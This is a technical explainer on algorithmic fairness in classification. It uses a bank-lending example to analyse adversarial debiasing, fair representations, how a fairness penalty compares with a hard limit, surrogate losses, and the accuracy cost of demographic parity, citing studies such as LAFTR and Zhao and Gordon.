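Since P(D = 0 | B) = 1 − P(D = 1 | B), this equals ½ × (1 + gap). Rearranging gives:

demographic parity gap = 2 × best balanced accuracy − 1

The bank approves 60% of A and rejects 60% of B. The adversary guesses A for approved applicants and B for rejected ones, so it is right 60% of the time, and the gap in approval rates is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If B had the higher approval rate, the adversary would swap its guesses. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) credits earlier work with the underlying idea of bounding disparate impact by how well a decision predicts the protected attribute.

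Suppose the bank uses group thresholds to approve exactly 250 people in each group. The decisions then contain no information about group membership, so the best balanced accuracy an adversary can get from them is 50%. But the scores haven't changed, and an adversary that guesses A for scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and B for the rest is still right 60% of the time. If another department applied a single threshold of 0.5 to the same scores, the 20-point gap would return.

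An adversary that receives scores therefore enforces more than parity in one set of decisions. It can also penalize differences that barely affect the earlier penalties. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, an ideal adversary identifies every person's group. Such a strict penalty is appropriate for a loan decision with a threshold of 0.5, but far too strict for an interest rate that rises smoothly with the score.

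### Adversaries on an internal layer

The adversary can also take one of the network's internal layers as its input. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, LAFTR, in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. It is designed for a data owner who gives other companies a processed version of the data, the representation, without knowing what they will predict from it.

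Their main theorem limits the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation:

demographic parity gap ≤ 2 × best balanced accuracy − 1

The proof takes any such classifier and an adversary that copies its decisions, guessing one group for everyone approved and the other for everyone rejected. By the identity above, this adversary's balanced accuracy corresponds exactly to the classifier's gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well, so no such classifier's gap can exceed the bound. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalised odds, using an adversary that also receives the label.

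The bound requires the best possible adversary. If the adversary in training reaches 55% accuracy, which corresponds to a gap of 10 points, then some decision rule has a 10-point gap, but another rule could have a larger one. If a stronger adversary could reach 70%, a company could use the representation to make decisions with a 40-point gap.

Madras and colleagues also observe that using an ideal adversary that sees only decisions and labels would be equivalent to penalizing the gap directly. An adversary that sees the whole representation is stricter because it has more information.

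The choice of loss matters when one group is small. In an example from Madras and colleagues, 95% of people belong to the majority, and the representation is either 0 or 1. The minority makes up 3% of the people with a 0 and 40% of those with a 1. Since both shares are below half, an adversary trained with cross-entropy guesses "majority" for everyone, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Guessing "minority" for everyone with a 1 would be right for 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which reveals a possible gap of 37 points between the groups. The cross-entropy penalty would no longer track this gap, although it would not vanish, because the adversary's estimated probabilities still differ. Madras and colleagues instead average the adversary's errors within each group, but they note that this loss can be hard to optimise.

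LAFTR was tested on the medical records of more than 60,000 patients, where the protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The trained representation was then used to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions that were not used in its training. LAFTR had the smallest equalised odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, and its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of an unrestricted model trained directly on each task. An adversary given only the output and label did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty.

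*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) retested leading methods on tasks only weakly related to the training task. On some health tasks, the representations meant to be fair produced larger demographic parity gaps than the unfair baseline. A data owner who checks only the training task can therefore overestimate how fair later uses will be.

### Weak adversaries and unstable training

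A weak adversary can miss the same differences as a simple penalty. In the earlier example with equal average scores (all 0.55 in one group, half 0.9 and half 0.2 in the other), a logistic regression that uses only the score cannot predict the group better than chance if the groups are equally large. An adversary that can guess one group for middling scores and the other for extreme scores is always right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defeating an adversary restricted to linear functions guarantees only that no linear relationship remains.

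Even an adversary with enough capacity can fail during training. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from an internal layer. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time, and the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, as intended. They then froze each network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same layer.

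| Task and protected attribute | New classifier's accuracy, ordinary training | New classifier's accuracy, adversarial training | Gap still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

The last column applies the identity to the results after adversarial training. Some rule built on the layer would have a demographic parity gap at least this large, though the network's own decisions could have a smaller one. Adversarial training reduced the recoverable information, but the adversary's score was a misleading measure of how much remained. One likely reason is that the adversary was trained against a network that kept changing, while the new classifier was trained on a fixed one.

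Larger adversaries, higher penalty weights and groups of adversaries all helped in some cases, but none removed all the information. Five adversaries cut the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn its main task. With a penalty weight of 5, its sentiment predictions were no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg advise checking every network with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. One such classifier reached 59.7% on unseen tweets, compared with 56.0% on the original test data.

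Others have found the same problem since. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's success declined during training, but a simple logistic regression could still recover much of the protected information afterwards. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), by contrast, reports better protection than earlier methods on eight datasets and proves that, under certain conditions, training can converge without leaking group information.

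A network's structure can also cause leakage. If a layer gives every distinct input a distinct output, it keeps all the information about the group and can only make it harder to extract. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) therefore asks developers of new methods to explain how their networks discard information, for example by adding randomness or rounding values coarsely.

The competition between the two classifiers can also make training oscillate. Suppose the adversary learns to guess A for high scores. The predictor responds by raising scores in group B, possibly until they exceed those in group A. The adversary then reverses its guesses, and the predictor moves the scores back. Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy" because the wrong settings quickly make training diverge. Their own model at first tended towards demographic parity when they wanted equalised odds,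 and they corrected this by gradually increasing the penalty weight. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) ran adversarial training from 100 random starting points on a small artificial problem. The results varied widely, and training rarely produced a representation from which the group truly could not be recovered. Larger comparisons of fairness methods also report instability.

The mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that exclude these problems. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires both classifiers to converge and the loss to have a shape that, as they admit, it does not have for most neural networks. *FairITR* (2026), which uses an adversary to train rules for choosing medical treatments, proves that decisions are independent of the protected attribute only at the global optimum of the training problem.

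The predictor can also defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same decision, which carries no information about group membership. In Celis and Keswani's tests on their synthetic data, the method of Zhang and colleagues produced such uniform decisions on the three datasets with the highest correlation between label and group. Celis and Keswani's own version adds a direct penalty on the difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary.

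### Encoding the group and using it

A representation that reveals the group isn't always faulty. One can guess the group from the bank's scores with 60% accuracy simply because repayment rates differ. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that being able to recover the group does not by itself show that a model is unfair, and that removing all such information can create new disparities.

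The paper compares making the representation's distribution the same in both groups, which guarantees demographic parity, with making it the same in both groups among people with the same label, which guarantees equalised odds. The main test used Dutch census data with half the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate, which widened the difference in base rates. The paper aligned the groups using a method without an adversary because it removed group information more effectively.

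| Training | Ranking quality | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 30 points | 5 points |
| Same distribution overall | 0.71 | 1 point | 31 points |
| Same distribution within each label | 0.89 | 27 points | 3 points |

Ranking quality is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Full alignment achieved demographic parity but ranked people much less accurately and greatly worsened equalised odds. The artificial change to the base rates makes these declines look larger than they would be in many real datasets, but the fact that performance declined follows from the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds.

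Parikh and colleagues also found that no method they tested removed group information completely. They suspect that incomplete removal explains some of the benefits in earlier studies, because it may have reduced the model's use of the group as a shortcut without destroying information the model needed.

### Networks that learn the group to equalise decisions

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that networks trained with an output penalty for demographic parity often encode group membership more strongly in their internal layers than ordinary networks do.

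One experiment used the CelebA photographs, about 200,000 faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". Nine attributes gave 72 ordered pairs, with one attribute as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair, networks were trained with 12 penalty weights, including zero, using the squared gap between mean scores as the penalty. Each network was then frozen, and a linear classifier was trained to guess the protected attribute from that network's last internal layer.

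In 71 of the 72 pairs, guesses were more accurate at higher penalty weights, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

The lending example suggests why. The bank can equalise approvals most accurately by setting a separate threshold for each group. A network that never receives the group as an input can have the same effect by inferring it from other features and raising the scores of people who appear to belong to B. This inference becomes more useful as the parity penalty gets stronger.

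To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or heads, one for the target and one for the protected attribute, and merged them after training:

final score = target score + a₁ × inferred group + a₂

The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one but adjusts scores according to inferred sex. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, it matched the decisions of the penalised "attractive" networks about as closely as networks retrained from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's inferred group with a typical value for the other group. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the networks closest to parity, whereas retraining alone changed about 7%. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and it was hard to tell whether the network treated the sexes differently.

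Lohaus and colleagues tested mean-gap penalties and a method that changes training labels, but not adversarial training. They expect an adversary on the last layer to prevent the effect there, but leave open whether earlier layers would still encode the group. They conclude only that some methods show the effect on some datasets. Sex is also unusually easy to infer from photographs.

An adversary that sees only the output leaves the internal layers free to encode the group, and training against it can reward the model for using the group. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, the model receives the group, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement that is on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of about 0.7. With an adversary on the output, the measurement's weight is 0.6 and the group's is −0.6, so the model uses the group to cancel the difference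 in the measurement.

Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs is therefore not enough to make a model group-blind, and neither is defeating an adversary on the last layer. Parikh and colleagues point out that if two groups differ, a model may have to treat similar people from each group differently to give both groups the same distribution. A developer who claims that a model is group-blind would need to test whether inferred group membership changes its decisions, as Lohaus and colleagues did. They argue that some of the networks they studied would probably be unlawful in many US settings.

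## When a limit and a penalty give the same classifier

A bank that limits the demographic parity gap and a bank that penalises it can end up with the same classifier. Suppose a classifier minimises error + λ × gap, where λ is the penalty weight, and its gap is 10 points. Any classifier with a lower error and a gap of 10 points or less would have a lower total, so none exists. The original classifier therefore also has the lowest error possible under a 10-point limit. It is harder to start from a chosen limit and find a weight that gives the same classifier, and sometimes no such weight exists.

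### From a limit to a weight

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out when a suitable weight does exist. They treat the classifier's own decisions as guesses about the group, so that approval is a guess of A and rejection a guess of B. Training then minimises:

error in predicting repayment − λ × error in predicting the group

Because of the minus sign, the objective favors decisions that predict group membership poorly. If each group's error rate counts equally, the accuracy of these predictions increases with the demographic parity gap, by the same identity that applies to an adversary. This penalty needs no second classifier because the decision itself serves as the prediction of group membership.

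A limit on the ratio of approval rates takes the same form, with different weights for the two kinds of wrong guess. For the four-fifths rule, rejecting a member of A has weight 4/9 and approving a member of B has weight 5/9. The ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when the weighted error is at least 4/9, or 44.4%. The bank rejects 40% of A and approves 40% of B, so its weighted error is 40% and it fails the rule. It would pass if it approved 48% of B, which would raise the weighted error to 44.4%. The weights depend on the required ratio, so a developer who uses a penalty to reach a ratio has to tune a second number as well as λ.

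Linear programming shows that a weight exists. If there are finitely many types of applicant, the probability of approving each type fully describes a rule. The bank has eight types, one for each score in each group. The error and the gap are weighted sums of these eight probabilities, so by a standard duality theorem there is a λ for which the best rule under the limit is also a best rule under the penalty. This result requires that the bank may use lotteries, because the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

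### The optimal rules

The best group-aware rule follows from the effect of a single approval. Approving an applicant who would repay with probability p, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2p. As in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the penalty adds 2λ mistakes for an approval in group A and subtracts 2λ for one in group B. Approval is worthwhile when the sum is negative, which gives these rules:

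approve in A if p > 1/2 + λ

approve in B if p > 1/2 − λ

The 1/2 is the ordinary threshold when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and λ is the correction for the gap. If the groups differ in size, the correction is λ divided by twice the group's share of applicants. The thresholds stop moving once the gap reaches zero, because a further shift would open a gap in favour of B.

A group-blind rule can't use the group, but it can use a, the probability that a person with these features belongs to A. With groups of equal size, the best rule is:

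approve if p > 1/2 + λ × (2a − 1)

When the features give no information about the group, a is 1/2 and the correction disappears. When they identify the group with certainty, the rule is the same as the group-aware one. At λ = 0.1, an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.55 and features found mostly in group A (a = 0.9) faces a threshold of 0.58, so the bank rejects the applicant, as it would a member of group B with the same features.

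The best rule depends on *a*, which helps explain why Lohaus and colleagues found that a parity penalty can make networks encode the group more strongly.

If the bank knows only the scores, a is 2/3 at a score of 0.8, 1/2 at 0.6 and 0.4, and 1/3 at 0.2. The correction is therefore zero for the borderline applicants at 0.6 and 0.4, whose decisions could be changed with the least loss. To narrow the gap, the bank would have to reject people who score 0.8 or approve people who score 0.2, and the penalty makes this worthwhile only when λ reaches 0.9.

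For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the score instead of adding to it. An approval affects the true positive rate only if the person would repay, which has probability p. In the example, 28% of all applicants are repayers from group A and 22% are repayers from group B, which gives:

approve in A if p × (1 − λ/0.56) > 1/2

approve in B if p × (1 + λ/0.44) > 1/2

At λ = 0.05, the thresholds are about 0.55 in group A and 0.45 in group B.

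Menon and Williamson use a training method suggested by these formulas. They fit one model for the label and another for the group, then combine the two, so trying a new λ requires no retraining. They compared this with the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues on a German credit dataset, with age over 25 as the protected attribute. The two methods were generally competitive, and the combined models made fewer errors at the strictest settings. On synthetic data, the combined models did slightly worse at strict settings until both methods received squared features as inputs. Menon and Williamson suspect that plain logistic regression had estimated the probabilities badly.

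Others derived similar rules directly from the limit. For exact equal opportunity, Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues gave a formula for each group's threshold and used unlabelled data to calibrate it. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) gave the optimal rule for any permitted gap, so a developer can choose a gap and search for the matching correction. They also showed that resampling the training data, weighting errors differently during training and setting thresholds afterwards can all lead to this rule. With perfect estimates, the three methods would therefore give the same classifier. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold corrections to several protected attributes at once.

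Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* that the best rule may also need random decisions for people exactly at a threshold, like the lottery the bank needed for exact parity.

### No weight singles out ten points

In the example, the lowest possible error is 0.30 with no gap and 0.28 with a gap of 0.20, and it falls by 0.1 for each unit of gap allowed. The penalised total is therefore:

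0.30 − 0.1 × gap + λ × gap

Below λ = 0.1, a larger gap gives a lower total, so the penalty doesn't change the bank's choice and the gap stays at 20 points. Above 0.1, the best rule removes the whole gap. At exactly 0.1, every gap from 0 to 20 points gives a total of 0.30. The ten-point rule is then one of many optimal rules, consistent with the theorem, but minimising the objective may not select it. Menon and Williamson warn about this and describe an extreme case in which every classifier minimises the penalised objective.

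The difficulty arises because every changed decision lowers accuracy by the same amount. Suppose instead that scores near the threshold were spread evenly, with 1% of each group in every interval of 0.01. A weight of 0.05 would then leave a gap of 10 points, and a weight of 0.1 would close it. Removing the first ten points would lower accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, and removing the last ten would lower it by another 0.75. Zeng and colleagues prove that the trade-off is convex for demographic parity and several other criteria, so each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Where each reduction lowers accuracy by strictly more than the last, each limit has its own weight. Models that produce only a few distinct scores, such as small decision trees, are more likely to have the bank's problem.

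Squaring the gap solves part of the problem. The total becomes 0.30 − 0.1 × gap + λ × gap², which is lowest at a gap of 0.05/λ, provided that this is at most 0.20. A weight of 0.5 gives a gap of 10 points, but no weight gives zero. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) gives the general condition for an institution penalized for its gap. Exact parity is optimal only if λ times the slope of the penalty at a gap of zero is at least as large as the loss per unit of gap from closing the last of it. A squared penalty has zero slope there, so even a very large λ leaves a small gap.

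The bank also has to know how much accuracy it would lose by closing the gap before it can choose the weight. If that loss were twice as large, the squared penalty with λ = 0.5 would leave the full 20-point gap.

A third option is to penalise only the part of the gap above 10 points. Any λ above 0.1 then gives the same classifier as the ten-point rule.

| λ | Penalty on the gap | Penalty on the squared gap | Penalty on the gap above 10 points |
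|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.1 | Anything from 0 to 20 | 20 points | Anything from 10 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 0 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 0 points | 1 point | 10 points |

The last column works because the penalty includes the limit. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. They exclude this kind of penalty from their criticism for a similar reason, and regard it as a proper method of constrained optimisation.

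### Solutions that no weight can reach

The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no other model is at least as good on both accuracy and disparity and better on one. A weighted sum can miss some of these models altogether. Suppose the bank must choose one of three classifiers, without a lottery:

| Classifier | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 20 points | 28% |
| Middle | 10 points | 29.5% |
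| Equal rates | 0 points | 30% |

All three classifiers are on the frontier, and a 10-point limit selects the middle one. With a penalty of weight λ on the gap, the middle classifier beats the most accurate one only if λ exceeds 0.15, and beats the equal-rates one only if λ is below 0.05, so no weight selects it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies, where a weighted sum can never select the one with the highest value. Scoring each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, instead of by a sum, does find all three.

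The bank could also use the most accurate classifier for a random half of applicants and the equal-rates classifier for the rest. The average gap would then be 10 points and the average error 29%, which is better than the middle classifier. This is why the equivalence between a limit and a penalty holds for randomised rules but can fail for a bank that has to deploy a single neural network.

Ramirez and colleagues give a simpler mathematical example, adapted from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. Here cos x represents the error and sin x represents the gap. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

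The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. This total is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, and between those points it lies above the straight line joining the two values, so the minimum is always at one end. If λ is below 1, the result is x = π/2, which has the largest possible gap. If λ is above 1, the result is x = 0, which has no gap and the largest possible error. For this limit, the standard weight from the theory of convex problems is about 0.58. At that weight, the correct answer has a total of about 1.15, the highest in the range.

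Adjusting the weight during training does not automatically solve the problem. Plain Lagrangian updates oscillated or stopped at one end. Damping makes the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as past ones, and damped updates reached the correct answer at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

The example proves that a fixed weight can fail, but not that it often does in fairness problems. Choosing at random between the two ends would also do better here, with an average gap of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues respond to the question of how often a fixed weight fails by saying that a developer can't easily check for this failure in advance, because that would require solving the constrained problem near the chosen limit.

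### When surrogates lead to the right rule

The equivalence concerns the classifier's actual decisions, which gradient training replaces with surrogates. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) works out when minimising a surrogate objective still gives the optimal decisions for a chosen λ.

For demographic parity, the conditions depend on the slopes of the losses at the decision boundary. Raising a score there must reduce the loss for a positive label relative to the loss for a negative one. The slopes must also balance so that the boundary falls at the right threshold. A further condition, specific to fairness, is that the difference in slope between the two labels must equal the difference between the two groups. If the group term were twice as steep as this requires, training with λ would produce the best rule for 2λ. Equal opportunity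 has similar conditions, adjusted for the share of positive labels.

One combination that meets the conditions is the usual logistic loss with the covariance of Zafar and colleagues as a penalty. Given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the trained score for groups of equal size is:

p − λ × (2a − 1)

Approving everyone above 1/2 then reproduces the optimal group-blind rule exactly.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a classifier can have zero covariance and still have a large gap, because Song and colleagues fix the weight, not the covariance. For a group-aware version of the bank's classifier, the covariance reaches zero at a λ of about 0.05, but no decision changes until λ reaches 0.1. Limiting the covariance to zero would therefore stop the correction halfway to that point and leave the whole 20-point gap.

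The weight also has an upper limit, because this penalty falls without bound as scores in group A fall and scores in group B rise. For the bank, the limit is λ = 0.2. Above it, training could keep lowering the total by pushing the scores of group A's weakest applicants towards minus infinity, so there would be no best classifier. Weights between 0.1 and 0.2 are also a problem, because they would reverse the gap.

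Song and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect training. If the surrogate objective is within 0.02 of its minimum, the objective for actual decisions is within 0.1 of its own minimum. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 for actual decisions, training would have to bring the surrogate objective within 0.0002 of its minimum.

In their simulation for demographic parity, the upper limit on the weight was 1.18 on their scale. They trained the model on 20,000 examples, repeated this 20 times, and varied one setting at a time. The decisions were closest to optimal when the settings met the conditions, and became much worse once the weight exceeded the limit. The model received the true probabilities of the label and the group, so the simulation tests the theory under ideal conditions, not how well the method learns from ordinary features.

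The more realistic credit application uses 150,000 consumer records from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The positive label is serious delinquency, meaning a payment at least 90 days late within two years. The protected attribute is whether the borrower is under 25, and the model doesn't use age when it makes predictions. Missing a delinquent borrower is weighted four times as heavily as wrongly flagging a reliable one.

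| Model | Penalty weight | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0 | 12.7 points |
| Support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.15 points |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 48.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.4 | 0.5 points |

At a penalty of 0.9, the cost of the support vector machine's mistakes was almost the same as without a penalty. At a penalty of 2, the gap was nearly four times its original size, because the penalty kept raising younger borrowers' scores after the gap had closed. A higher score marks a borrower as riskier.

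The near-zero gaps are less precise than they look. Only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and about 220 of those became delinquent. A true positive rate measured on so few people has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a measured gap of 0.15 points is partly luck. Song and colleagues also appear to have picked the best weight using the same predictions they used to measure the gap. The reduction from 12.7 points is probably real, but a new group of young borrowers could easily show a gap of several points.

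### The cost of finding a weight

The two models needed different penalty weights, 0.9 and 0.4, for the same data and criterion. This supports one of Ramirez and colleagues' main complaints, that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own and rarely carries over from one problem to another. With several requirements, the developer also has to choose all the weights together.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate how much computation the search for a penalty weight can take, using a network that recognises handwritten digits and may keep at most half of its connections. The first two penalty weights left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections. It took five more training runs, each with a weight between the best candidates so far, to reach 50.5%, which was close enough to the target. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a constrained method can do this in one run. Accuracy on the training data was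 above 99.9% in all seven runs, so in this case the search wasted computation without visibly hurting the model.

Their other experiment trained a simple classifier on 400 points, requiring its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. The classifier closest to the 70% target, at 75%, had an accuracy of 74%. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. The 15 largest reached the target with an accuracy of 84%, and the five smallest, including zero, did not.

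The experiment somewhat overstates the constrained method's advantage. The successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, between two of the tested weights, 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it does not show that no suitable weight exists. It also limits an average probability, which has a usable gradient, rather than a gap in decisions between groups.

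The Lagrangian method added little computation, about 5% per run in this experiment and under 2% for the digits. For a large network, avoiding even one additional training run would save far more than that. The saving is much smaller when the bank can change λ without retraining, as with group thresholds or Menon and Williamson's two-model method.

### Holding someone to a limit

Ramirez and colleagues consider accountability the more fundamental issue. A claim that the gap is at most 5 points is true or false, so outsiders can check it, and raising the limit to 8 points is a visible change. With a penalty, a developer can relax the requirement by lowering λ, which looks like routine tuning. The developer might then report the accuracy but not the gap.

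This argument is strong support for publishing a limit, but weaker support for any particular training method. A bank could train with a penalty, promise a gap of at most 5 points and reject any model that exceeds it. A bank could also truthfully report that it had met a limit on a loose surrogate, even though its decisions showed a large gap. In both cases, outsiders need a stated limit and a measurement of the actual decisions.

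Ramirez and colleagues consider several objections to constrained training. One is that penalties fit easily into standard training software and often give an acceptable result after moderate tuning. They reply that Lagrangian methods can use much of the same software, and that an acceptable trade-off does not necessarily meet a requirement. Constrained training can also be hard, especially with noisy mini-batches, and damping adds its own settings. They see this as a reason to improve constrained methods, because a penalty leaves the same noise and non-convexity and adds the problem of choosing a weight. They accept that a model may meet its limit in training and violate it on new data, but point out that a penalty offers no better protection.

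The objection to limits that Ramirez and colleagues accept most fully is that some goals are preferences rather than requirements. If nobody can justify a particular cut-off, a limit creates a sharp boundary that the problem doesn't have. A bank with a 5-point limit would reject a model with a gap of 5.1 points even if it were far more accurate than any permitted model. With a penalty, the bank could weigh the extra 0.1 points against the gain in accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties, or methods that optimise several objectives, for such preferences and for proxy measures without a clear threshold.

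A penalty is also the natural choice when the gap has a known price. In the lending example, λ = 0.1 treats one percentage point of gap as equal to one wrong decision per 1,000 applicants. If a regulator charged the bank a fee for each point of gap, the bank could convert the fee into a weight and train the classifier to minimize the total cost of fees and mistakes. Setting its own limit on the gap could not lower that total and might raise it.

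## What equal rates cost, and who bears it

The bank in the lending example can close its demographic parity gap by setting a separate threshold for each group, which lowers its accuracy only from 72% to 70%. Other lenders could lose much more accuracy. The loss depends on how many decisions a lender has to reverse, how sure it was of them, and whether it may use the protected attribute to choose which ones to reverse.

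### What determines the loss

If an applicant would repay with probability p, reversing the bank's best guess about them loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average. In the example, exact parity requires 100 reversals, each of which loses 0.2 correct decisions. If every approved applicant instead scored 0.9 and every rejected applicant 0.1, the bank would still need 100 reversals, but each would lose 0.8, and accuracy would fall by 8 points.

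A perfect predictor would start with a gap of only 12 points, and closing it would mean reversing 60 correct predictions.

| What the bank can predict | Gap with no limit | Accuracy with no limit | Accuracy at exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four scores in the example | 20 points | 72% | 70% |
| Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 only | 20 points | 90% | 82% |
| Every outcome | 12 points | 100% | 94% |

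When the bank has better information, fewer people are near the threshold, so parity reduces its accuracy more. But the bank is still more accurate at parity than it would be with worse information. A small loss of accuracy may therefore just mean that the model was weak to begin with.

Zeng and colleagues proved that the trade-off between accuracy and parity is convex. This is a practical reason to allow a small gap between groups, because closing the last few points usually reduces accuracy the most.

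### A lower bound on error

No method can beat the 94% in the last row. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier satisfying demographic parity obeys:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates

If 56% of group A would repay and the bank approves only 50% of the group, the applicants it wrongly refuses must make up at least 6% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate r, so with a base rate of 0.44 in group B, the two error rates add up to at least |0.56 − r| + |r − 0.44|. This sum is never less than 0.12, the distance between the two base rates, so at least one group must have an error rate of 6% or more.

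If the bank allows some gap, the bound falls by the size of that gap. With an allowed gap of 5 points, the error rates must add up to at least 7 points.

The bound has no practical effect on the bank's actual scores, whose error rates already add up to 56 points without any constraint and 60 points at parity. It matters only for very good predictors under demographic parity. Equalised odds has no similar bound because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

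Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on the Adult census data with an adversary on its last hidden layer. In their data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points. The separate rates below are calculated from the sum and difference of the two error rates, which they reported.

| Penalty weight | Demographic parity gap | Overall error | Error for men | Error for women |
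|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

At a weight of 5, the network had closed most of the gap and lost about one point of accuracy. Raising the weight to 50 lost another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The overall error understates the effect on women, who were about a third of the data. At a weight of 5, the error rate had risen by 1.5 points for women and about half a point for men.

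Zhao and Gordon also prove that giving both groups the same internal representation helps to equalise their error rates if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. The experiment offers little support for this, since the difference in error rates stayed close to 11 points at every weight.

### The price of ignoring the group

The 70% in the lending example assumes a group-aware rule. A group-blind rule that uses only the score does far worse, because it can narrow the gap only by changing decisions at 0.8 and 0.2. Group A has 100 more people than group B at 0.8 and 100 fewer at 0.2, so the bank must approve the same share of people at both scores to reach parity.

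This makes the score useless for 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so the bank decides correctly for half of them. For the other 400, it can still approve those who score 0.6 and reject those who score 0.4, which is correct 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is (300 + 240) / 1,000 = 54%, only 4 points better than approving everyone. One of the rules that achieve this best accuracy lends only to applicants who score 0.6 and rejects those who score 0.8. Even if the rates may differ by 10 points, the blind rule is 63% accurate, compared with 71% for group thresholds.

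Using a feature correlated with group membership recovers most of the loss. Suppose 90% of each group lives in its own neighbourhood, and neighbourhood adds no information about repayment. The bank can then reject some people with a score of 0.6 in A's neighbourhood and approve some with 0.4 in B's. It has to reverse 125 decisions instead of 100 to reach parity, and accuracy is 69.5%. But about six members of B lose their loans because they live in A's neighbourhood, and about six members of A gain loans because they live in B's.

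Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that a group-blind rule can at best match group thresholds, because group thresholds are optimal when the scores are true probabilities. The result still holds if the bank also promises that no member of the disadvantaged group will lose a loan they would otherwise have received.

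Their main illustration uses 2,000 invented job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. The data also include hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but longer among women. An ordinary classifier was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. The covariance method of Zafar and colleagues roughly equalised the rates by favouring long hair, but accuracy dropped to 74%. Some women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some less experienced men with long hair gained places.

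Group-blindness explains only part of that drop. The formulas that generated the data imply hiring rates of about 55% for men and 15% for women. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, no rule with equal hiring rates could be more than about 80% accurate on such data, even if it used sex directly. Blindness also makes it arbitrary who gains and who loses within each sex.

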